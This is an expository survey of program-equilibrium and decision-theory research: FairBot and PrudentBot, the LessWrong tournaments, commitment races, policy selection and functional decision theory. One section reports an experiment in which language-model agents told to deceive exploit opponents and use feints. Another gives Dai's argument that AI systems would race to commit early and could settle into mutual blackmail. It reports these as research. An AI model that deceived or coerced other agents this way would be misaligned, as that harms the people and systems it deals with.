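FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 5 from this when it could safely have defected and got 6. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

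- The opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The opponent will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows what FairBot and PrudentBot each receive against four opponents.

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 6 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 5 |
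| PrudentBot | 5 | 5 |

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. To prove that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, it must prove that Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because an inconsistent system could prove anything, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used the weaker axioms for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

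Barasz and colleagues used the example of a person with a cold to answer readers who may think it unfair to defect against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, and the person could stay at home or go out and spread it. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

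PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining what "best" would mean. They studied "modal agents", which decide by testing what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. If two modal agents ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards the behaviour PrudentBot was designed to avoid. The best program to submit therefore depends on which opponents one expects to meet.

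Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because real agents can't exchange source code perfectly and the necessary computations might take far too long.

### The LessWrong tournaments

In 2013, the LessWrong user Alex Mennen organised a tournament in which people submitted programs for the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program once, could read its opponent's source code, and had ten seconds to respond. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

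*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* gives the scores of the 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's program, which usually defected, won with 39 points.

Luck had a large effect on the ranking. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, and that four-point range is larger than Sy's lead over third place. One reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

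| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Random, usually defected |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Random, half and half |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Random, half and half |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated opponents, but never cooperated in the official run |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated |

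Quinn's program came first on average. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that tried to simulate it twice would run out of time. Another entrant, selbram, had expected many opponents that imitated whoever they played, and far more mutual cooperation than there was. One reader concluded that people who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and neglected the simple ones.

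These results are weak evidence against the theory. The kind of proof search FairBot needs would probably not have finished in ten seconds. The contest also rewarded the highest rank, so a player could benefit from lowering a rival's score without gaining any points, which is not true in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

Another user ran a tournament in 2014 under different rules, described in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Each match lasted 100 rounds. Programs could simulate their opponents from any starting position but could not read their opponents' code. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and this repeated until there was a winner or a tie. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times with the same 11 programs.

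CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they tied with a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, after all three had cooperated to the end. All three used simulations to work out whether an opponent would punish defection. They generally cooperated with opponents that would and exploited the rest.

Knowing the number of rounds normally undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, a defection in the second-to-last round can't be punished either, and so on back to the first round. One participant pointed out that simulation can break this chain of reasoning. A program can cooperate until round 98 and then simulate the last two rounds. If it finds that its opponent is going to defect, it defects in all three remaining rounds. Mutual cooperation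 was worth 3 points a round, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. An opponent that plans a late defection can therefore get at most 3 points from those three rounds, instead of the 9 it would get by cooperating.

Some readers objected that this no longer tested program equilibrium, because a simulation reveals less than source code does. CliqueBot, for example, could not compare its source code with its opponent's. The 2014 results therefore show only that programs that can simulate one another's responses can sustain cooperation without formal proofs, which is a narrower conclusion than the proofs support. The tournament also had few entrants, and the programs were almost deterministic, so the 1,000 runs are close to one result repeated many times.

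### Language models as players

The entrants in both tournaments were people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every identifier with a meaningless string.

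In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match and then rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where this would help. The deceptive agents tried more often to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints, but they did not score substantially more than the agents they played.

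The experiment shows that language models can take part in open-source games, which earlier researchers had studied mostly in theory. It is less informative about the proofs. The agents met repeatedly, so they may have cooperated partly to avoid retaliation in later matches. Both games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, also have an obvious even-handed outcome, so the experiment does not show what the agents would do if each preferred a different way of cooperating.

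### Why the proofs do not settle a commitment race

The following game, invented for illustration, has no even-handed outcome. B can help A or do nothing. A can do B a large favour, a small favour or no favour. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's. As in the example put to Yudkowsky on the forum, A's payoffs are in lives saved and B's are in paperclips, so neither can compensate the other.

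| | B helps | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A does a large favour | 2, 4 | −4, 5 |
| A does a small favour | 5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does nothing | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the players can't read each other's code, each should do nothing, since that is better for it whatever the other does. Each then gets 0, which is also its security value, the most it can guarantee itself. Two deals would be better for both. In each, B helps A in return for a favour, which is small in the deal A prefers and large in the deal B prefers.

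Under Tennenholtz's general theorem, either deal can be a program equilibrium, and so can doing nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs, because each can submit a program that ignores the other's code. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds equilibria but doesn't remove the bad one.

Löb's theorem does not help the players choose between a small favour and a large one. Suppose A's program does a small favour if it can prove that B will help, and otherwise does nothing. If B's program helps whenever it can prove that A will do a favour of either size, the argument used for the two FairBots applies, so A does the small favour and B helps. But B could instead submit a program that helps only if it can prove that A will do a large favour. A's program never does a large favour, so B's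 program finds no proof and does nothing. A's program therefore cannot prove that B will help, so it also does nothing, and both players get 0.

The players therefore have to decide whether to submit a program that insists on their preferred deal or one that accepts either deal. Two programs that would accept either deal could toss a shared coin to choose one, which would be worth 3.5 to A and 2.5 to B on average. LessWrong contributors discussing Freaky Fairness had pointed out that programs that know each other's code can do this, or even play chess to decide who gets the money.

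| | B insists on a large favour | B accepts either deal |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on a small favour | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| A accepts either deal | 2, 4 | 3.5, 2.5 |

This is a version of Chicken. A does better by insisting if the chance that B will insist is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. B does better by insisting if the chance that A will insist is below 60 per cent. If each expects the other to be flexible, both will insist and get nothing. The programs can read each other perfectly, but only after both players have submitted them.

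If A can publish an unchangeable program before B submits one, A should publish the program that insists on a small favour. B's best reply is then to accept the deal for a payoff of 1. A's advantage comes from committing first, as it does for the driver who locks the steering wheel. The proofs take the programs as given, so they don't establish when a player should stop deliberating and submit one.

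Barasz and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their list of open problems, writing that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into "a coordination or bargaining game", and that they offer no insight into how to resolve it. A forum contributor had proposed using Löb's theorem to reach whatever outcome an accepted standard of fairness recommends, but conceded that this did not solve the bargaining problem; A and B would still have to accept the same standard.

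Evolution might select an equilibrium if successful programs become more common over time. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, this process led to more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when programs knew more about each other. The result does not carry over to A and B's game because they disagree about which deal is better, whereas both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

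Other researchers have looked for programs that are less fragile than CliqueBot. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result. To prevent two such programs from simulating each other forever, it has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that programs of this kind can't sustain every equilibrium covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, even with only two players. A smaller set of equilibria could make a clash less likely, but the players may still disagree about which one to play.

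*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers programs that can renegotiate. Each has a default plan and a rule for which other outcomes it would accept instead of the default result. A shared selection rule then picks from the outcomes both accept. In the favour game, renegotiation could improve the result for two programs that would otherwise get 0 each. The players don't need to bargain over the selection rule, because they can reach the same outcomes under any selection rule by changing what their programs will accept. But they can still conflict over which outcomes to accept, since A can list only the small favour and B only the large one.

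## Formal puzzles about how long to think before committing

The proofs about open-source games leave out the thinking a player does before submitting a program. Between 2010 and 2018, several LessWrong contributors studied that thinking and found problems in which an agent does worse because it has worked out more. The question of who moves first became one of how much an agent should compute before it fixes its policy.

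### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, Drescher sent a new version of Newcomb's problem to a private mailing list on decision theory. According to Timelines Wiki, Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so it has to reason about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's whole program. The problem then unfolds as follows:

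1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it has forecast.
2. The agent now knows whether the opaque box is full, and treats this as a fact that its choice cannot affect.
3. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 in outline without running the agent's program. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

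The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor would know only that the prediction depends on how it reasons, so if it followed TDT or UDT, it would take one box and get $1,000,000. Extra computing power hurts the stronger agent because simulating the predictor has the same effect as looking inside the box. The stronger agent treats the result as settled, although the predictor reached it by reasoning about the agent.

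Drescher said that Dai and others had already discussed a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky objected to "Smart Losers" on the grounds that smart agents win if less able players can predict them, but in Drescher's problem the less able party predicts the agent and the agent still loses.

Some readers thought the problem contradicted itself, since the agent treats the forecast as independent of its choice while the predictor forecasts that choice correctly. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong user orthonormal, shows there is no contradiction by proving what particular programs would do. One party searches proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, so it can prove what the other's program does by writing out every step. The other searches only short proofs, but uses standard set theory, which is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic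 is sound. The agent looks first for a proof that some act would yield $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

Suppose the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, but the predictor has a longer proof search. The agent can find a short proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof that either act yields more, and takes one box. The predictor traces the agent's program, confirms that the agent one-boxes, and fills the box.

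If their abilities are swapped, the agent can trace the predictor's program and prove what the forecast is. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will do this, so it leaves the $1,000,000 box empty.

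These results are theorems about the programs described, but they do not isolate the effect of computing power, because swapping the abilities changes the axioms as well as the length of the search. One commenter also pointed out that the losing agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor might be wrong, so two-boxing might be reasonable.

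### UDT2 and the decision to stop thinking

An agent using UDT1.1 can fall into the same trap. It chooses its policy before using its input, but it can't set aside conclusions it reaches while working out which policy is best. The forecast in Drescher's problem is such a conclusion and never appears in the agent's input.

Dai proposed a remedy, UDT2, on the mailing list in 2011. Slepnev described the idea in a blog post in September 2013, and Dai quoted his own description in January 2014 in a comment on the LessWrong post *Functional side effects*. The agent's mathematical intuition runs continuously, improving its estimates of logical facts. From time to time, the agent interrupts it and considers every program it could turn into. The agent evaluates what would follow from becoming each one, then becomes the program with the highest expected utility. One option is a program that lets the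 intuition run longer and then repeats the evaluation.

An agent using UDT1.1 chooses how to respond to its inputs. Under UDT2, it also chooses how to respond to its own later conclusions, and whether to keep thinking. Suppose an agent facing Drescher's problem pauses before it has simulated the predictor. It may estimate that becoming a program that just takes one box would yield $1,000,000. If it kept thinking, it would eventually learn the forecast, take both boxes and get $1,000, so it becomes the simple program and stops thinking.

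Nesov objected at once that UDT2 was only a special case of UDT1, in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t". He was right about the form of the outputs, but Dai's original theory did not specify how long the mathematical intuition should run before the agent consults it, and the agent's payoff in Drescher's problem depends on that. UDT2 remained a proposal, and Dai wrote that it was not entirely clear how to formulate it more precisely.

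### Ignoring one's own calculations

Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the 10^100th digit of pi as an example. The digit has only one possible value, but someone who has not computed it has no reason to think it more likely to be odd than even.

Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, gives the agent $10,000 provided it would have paid. Until someone computes the digit, paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. Once the agent computes that the digit is odd, it knows the $10,000 was never possible. An agent that ignores its observations but accepts its calculations will refuse to pay.

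A logically updateless agent would pay. Such an agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it assigned to logical facts before working them out. It therefore uses its observations and the conclusions it has computed only in the ways its policy specifies.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* objects that Omega now rewards how an agent thinks, not what it does. To find out what an agent would do if the digit were even, Omega has to change the digit somewhere in the agent's calculations. That change might miss an agent that computes the digit in an obscure way but affect another agent, so Omega could treat the two differently even if they always behave alike. This weakens the case for paying when the coin is a mathematical fact. It has less force against one-boxing in Drescher's problem, because there the one-boxing program actually ends up with more money, and nobody has to imagine a different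 digit.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), suggested how to build such an agent in "Updatelessness and Son of X" (2016). An agent is itself a computation, so it can't ignore every computation. Garrabrant proposed giving the part that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing power. This part uses whatever it can work out within that limit. It treats the results of longer computations like observations, and decides in advance how to act on each possible result. Such a policy is equivalent to a program that runs the longer computations and then acts on their results, so the design amounts to a very limited agent choosing which program to run once it has more resources.

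"Son of X" already meant whatever an agent following decision theory X would rewrite itself into, such as the one-boxing "son of CDT". Garrabrant argued that if an agent can rewrite itself and gains computing power over time, its son is logically updateless, because the later version follows a policy that its weaker predecessor chose. If he was right, designers would not have to add logical updatelessness, because many agents would adopt it on their own.

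The timing of the self-rewrite still matters. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that if Omega makes its offer first, becoming a son of X afterwards gives the agent no reason to pay. If Omega makes its prediction before the rewrite and its offer afterwards, a son of CDT would refuse to pay, because the rewrite cannot have caused the prediction. A son of EDT could still pay, because the rewrite is evidence of what Omega predicted.

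### Dai's warning of an arms race

Dai replied to Garrabrant's post in a comment that Timelines Wiki dates to 6 November 2016. He thought the proposal was the obvious next step and resembled UDT2, but he asked how much computing power the first stage should have. With too little, it may estimate logical facts so poorly that it picks a terrible policy, but with too much, it may learn facts that put it at a disadvantage in acausal bargaining, which is bargaining between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about or simulate each other.

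Dai then considered a case with several AI builders. Each would have a reason to give its system's first stage less time than would otherwise be best, so that the system could commit before learning of other systems' commitments. The builder could hope that the other systems would instead learn of its system's commitment and adapt to it. Dai called this a costly arms race and did not know how to prevent it.

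The 2016 version states the commitment race as a problem about computation. In the July 2009 thread on Schelling, Dai described an AI that gains by being the first to prove its source code to another AI. In the 2016 version, the AI gains by thinking less before it chooses, and it needs no message or proof because the other side can discover the commitment by reasoning.

One participant in the discussion proposed that each version of an agent be allowed to turn only into a limited agent that consults a powerful "oracle" for certain calculations. The participant warned that without this restriction, several agents could settle into stable blackmail that harms them all. Dai doubted the restriction would achieve much, since a limited agent could decide to build an unlimited one and hand over its resources.

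Another participant saw a disadvantage in using a poor decision theory but thought other problems in AI safety were far more pressing, because they seemed more likely to be fatal if left unsolved. Garrabrant planned to leave the time allowance as an adjustable number and find out what he could prove when it was high enough. He acknowledged that this would not settle how to choose the number.

### Policy selection

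Garrabrant's plan relied on logical inductors. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* describes a logical inductor as an algorithm from MIRI that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. It works like a market in which programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities that no efficient program can exploit for unlimited profit.

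Abram Demski, also at MIRI, turned the plan into a procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent consults the inductor at two stages, an early one, f(n), and a much later one, n. One choice for f(n) is the logarithm of n. If n is a million, the base-2 logarithm puts the early stage at about 20.

At the early stage, the agent considers a set of policies. Each policy p is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action. The agent selects the policy with the highest value of

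E_f(n)(U | the agent selects p)

which is the utility the early inductor expects if the agent selects p. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and lets the selected policy decide what to do with the results. Occasionally it picks a policy at random, so that it can learn what happens under policies it would not normally choose.

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor runs a logical inductor to a stage g(n) earlier than n. This removes the complication about axioms in orthonormal's proofs, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. The agent can see the forecast by stage n, but it chose its policy at stage f(n). If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce that choice and respond to it, so the agent chooses a policy of one-boxing at stage f(n).

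The agent's best strategy depends on how the predictor decides what to put in the box. If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 whenever it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance of one-boxing, the agent does best by one-boxing only slightly more than 95 per cent of the time. Taking both boxes about 5 per cent of the time adds about $50 on average to the $1,000,000. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to the estimated chance of one-boxing, the agent should always take one box.

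Under this procedure, the agent also pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). A designer who wants the agent to pay even when the digit is fairly easy to compute can make f(n) grow more slowly. But the agent then has to choose its policy while it still takes wilder possibilities seriously, and it needs longer to settle on reasonable policies. These results are asymptotic, so they describe what the agent does once n is large enough and guarantee nothing about any particular n.

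An agent may have the unwanted knowledge from the start. In another of Demski's cases, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and switches it on only after predicting that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent should select a policy of planting before it infers that it exists. If its starting assumptions include facts about itself, it may know that it exists too soon for policy selection to work.

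Christiano asked whether policy selection solved anything that UDT2 did not. Demski didn't think so, but he could define policy selection precisely, which nobody had done for UDT2. He still called policy selection a "dirty trick", because it works only if someone picks f(n) well and it offers no principle for doing so.

Demski also found a case, Troll Bridge, in which policy selection seems to fail whatever f(n) is. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for not crossing. If it crosses while choosing at random, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. Crossing on purpose is safe. But suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then never cross on purpose, so if it did cross, it would be choosing at random and would get 0. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also enables two FairBots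 to cooperate, it can then prove the statement itself, so it mistakenly refuses to cross.

A slower-growing f(n) only delays the failure, because the early stage will eventually be late enough for the market to find the proof. The argument for this failure is a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail. Christiano did not believe it, and suggested working out what would happen if a program with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. Demski expected that program to lose its money as soon as the market accepted the proof, but agreed that someone should check more thoroughly.

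### Whether anyone can choose the right moment

Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the beginning and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise such problems. The agent has to decide late enough to understand its situation, but early enough that it has not worked out the facts it would do better to ignore.

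Richard Ngo, commenting years later, suggested adding an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). Demski preferred to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore, because an agent that ignores too many could hand control to entities that people do not think exist, while one that ignores too few could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

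Martín Soto argued in the same discussion that extra stages cannot remove the trade-off, because the more they protect the agent from harmful knowledge, the more of the decision they leave to its least informed stage. He considered the problem unsolvable in general. To know which facts to learn before choosing a policy, an agent must either have started with lucky beliefs or have already thought hard, and so learned the facts it wanted to avoid. Soto did not prove this formally, and his argument does not rule out a choice of f(n) that works well in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

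### Logical time

If one agent can learn of another's commitment by reasoning, clock time doesn't reliably show who committed first. Demski (2018) introduces "logical time" as an alternative in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, crediting an earlier post by Garrabrant and a conference call in which someone coined the term. Logical time orders agents by who reasons about whose decision. Suppose a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that it would lose the game, and makes another move. The player is logically later than the imagined game because the real move depends on it.

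An agent that predicts another places itself later in logical time than the decision it predicts. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later. Demski remarked that this is not always wise, because in games like Chicken a player in a sense wants to be earlier. A driver who works out that the other will go straight has to swerve, just as if the other had visibly locked the steering wheel. This can happen even if the driver who swerves decided a day earlier by the clock, because that driver may have predicted a choice the other had not yet made.

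Demski used the idea to reinterpret one-shot games. An agent can study simpler versions of its game, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat these as earlier rounds. It can then cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma on the condition that its opponent cooperated in the earlier "rounds", which is how players sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

But repetition doesn't help the players agree on an outcome, because almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, including nearly constant defection. Tennenholtz's theorem similarly allows many outcomes when programs read each other's code. Demski pointed out that an agent should learn from its opponent and also try to shape what the opponent learns. In Chicken, an agent might learn to go straight every time because this teaches the other driver to swerve, but if both drivers learn to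 go straight, neither swerves.

Logical time can also appear to loop when two agents predict each other. Demski thought that the loop is never quite complete with real computations. A predictor that does not run the agent's program to the end always has some chance of being wrong, so the later agent adds a little information. The later essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* develops a related idea for programs that read each other's source code, where the flow of information also matters more than the order of events.

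Demski called logical time an informal aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously or try to define it formally. His remark about Chicken therefore describes the first-mover problem but does not prove that agents would race.

### Thinking longer or committing earlier

The dilemma is how much computation, t, an agent should perform before it fixes its policy. If t is small, the agent may choose badly because it has poor estimates of its policy's consequences. If t is large, it may work out others' commitments before it fixes its own policy. If it then treats those commitments as settled, its best response is to yield. Agents that can foresee this response benefit from committing at a smaller t.

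The $10 split can illustrate both drawbacks with invented numbers. Suppose each AI can either hurry or think longer before fixing its demand. If both think longer, they split the money evenly. If only one hurries, it demands $9, and the other works this out and accepts $1. But a hurried policy has a 40 per cent chance of containing a mistake that ruins the agreement and leaves both with nothing. If both hurry, their demands clash and neither gets anything. The table gives A's average payoff, then B's.

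| | B thinks longer | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks longer | $5.00, $5.00 | $0.60, $5.40 |
| A hurries | $5.40, $0.60 | $0, $0 |

An AI that expects the other to think longer should hurry, even though hurrying reduces the two AIs' combined payoff from $10 to $6. If b is the chance of a mistake, hurrying against a patient opponent is worth $9(1 − b), which is more than the $5 from an even split whenever b is below 4/9. If the patient opponent had a policy of refusing the remaining $1, that policy would itself be an early commitment.

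An agent facing a single weak predictor may have a good moment to stop thinking, after it has understood the problem but before it has computed the predictor's forecast. Two bargainers may have no such moment, because either can commit earlier, and the other must then choose its policy even earlier to avoid learning of that commitment first.

More computing power does not remove the dilemma. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey that first appeared as a series of posts in 2018, describes agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's models must fit inside its environment, so they can't represent that environment in every detail. If the environment contains other agents that are also reasoning, even a powerful agent can't work out everything relevant before choosing its policy. The survey treats reasoning about observations one might have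 made as one of the unsolved problems.

By 2018, the formal work covered only part of the dilemma. Orthonormal had proved that an agent can lose because it can compute a predictor's forecast, and Demski had asymptotic arguments that choosing a policy earlier avoids the loss. The claim that several agents would race to choose earlier rested on Dai's informal argument about incentives, though Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* later credited Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with having already described the problem. Demski did not know how two agents using policy selection would play even the Prisoner's Dilemma. He expected the answer to change dramatically if they had different functions f(n), so that one agent fixed its policy before the other.

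## Published papers and philosophers' reviews

Some of the LessWrong contributors who worked on when an agent should commit also wrote up the underlying theories for academic readers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the fullest account. It discusses blackmail at length, but only with a blackmailer whose behaviour is fixed in advance. The philosophers who reviewed the theory objected to other things, so the commitment problem played almost no part in its academic reception.

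### From timeless to functional decision theory

The Singularity Institute published *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010, outside any journal. In it, Yudkowsky claims that an agent using CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares retell one of his arguments, in which someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing before the predictor predicts her choice, and the other commits her to not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. She signs the first because it makes the predictor likely to fill the box, and declines the second because not smoking wouldn't prevent cancer. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently one-box and smoke, but the contracts show that the two problems differ even by the standards of CDT.

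Danny Hintze compared four decision theories in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), which Yudkowsky and Soares list as a doctoral dissertation. They cite it in discussing Parfit's hitchhiker, who is left stranded if he follows either CDT or EDT.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argued that neither of the two standard formulations of decision theory describes an ideal procedure that an AI system could approximate. It recommended work instead on policy selection, which Dai had adopted in UDT1.1 and which TDT lacks, and on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a computation had a different output.

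Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem called XOR blackmail. "XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she would pay, or the house is infested and she would refuse.

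If she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under CDT she should refuse, because her payment has no effect on the termites. She should also refuse under functional decision theory (FDT), the name Soares and Yudkowsky gave to their version of these ideas, because a policy of paying costs more on average. If p is the chance of an infestation, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × p on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000 × (1 − p) more than that.

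Levinstein and Soares published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020. They claimed that FDT solves the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, including a new one in which the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act would do better if one held fixed everything the agent's choice does not cause. In the abstract of their 2017 manuscript, they called these counterexamples "fatal", but they left the word out of the published abstract.

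The title of "Cheating Death in Damascus" refers to an old story that Gibbard and Harper had made into a decision problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death relies on a perfect prediction of where the man will be, and goes there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under functional decision theory (FDT) he stays, because Death will find him in either city and staying saves $1,000.

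A man who follows CDT treats Death's location as independent of his own choice. He wants to flee when he expects to stay, and vice versa. One proposed remedy is for him to become uncertain about his own choice until both options look equally good. If he stays with probability s, staying seems worth $1,000,000 × (1 − s), and fleeing seems worth $1,000,000 × s − $1,000. These are equal when s is 50.05 per cent. Suppose someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The coin would give him an even chance of living, but he declines it because he is already choosing as though he had that chance.

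The journal's editors and referees thought the proposal worth debating, which doesn't mean they accepted it. The article appeared more than ten years after the forum posts on which functional decision theory (FDT) builds, so its publication date is a poor guide to when the idea arose.

### What functional decision theory leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares base FDT on "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems subjunctively depend on the same function if they both compute it, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus are an example. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on a common function, and changing one colour would not change the other.

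An FDT agent has a probability distribution P, observations x, and a graph G showing what depends on what, including the outputs of functions. It selects the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

which is the expected value V of the outcome after the same kind of surgery as in TDT. A CDT agent conditions on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x to determine which output to change, such as its response to a full box or its response to an empty one.

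Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows the effect. The agent can see into both boxes, and the first holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. If the agent would take both boxes when the second is empty, then taking only the second when it is full has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Taking both when it is full has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million, whereas under CDT and EDT it should take both boxes.

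Yudkowsky and Soares's theory looks updateless, but they do not describe it that way consistently. When they apply their definition to the transparent boxes, their formula also conditions on the box being full. Taken literally, it would give $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so taking both would be the better choice. Their arithmetic includes cases in which the box is empty, so the extra condition is probably a slip.

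The paper is less clear about when the agent should fix P, her model of the world. It allows P to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". In counterfactual mugging, which is not among the paper's nine numbered dilemmas, whether the agent should pay depends on when P is fixed. She should pay if P dates from before the coin toss, as under UDT, but refuse if P already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, as under TDT.

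Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as choosing among acts. They preferred a version that chooses policies, but set it aside because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Dai's game with two numbered copies is one such dilemma, so FDT as written is closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1. LessWrong's wiki entry on timeless decision theory nevertheless describes TDT as "replaced" by FDT.

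### Threats in the functional decision theory paper

Soares and Fallenstein also devised "mechanical blackmail", which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their last numbered dilemma. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment.

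A victim who has received the demand should pay under CDT and EDT, because refusing would cost $1,000,000. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because the blackmailer would not have started the program if she had predicted a refusal.

| Dilemma | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
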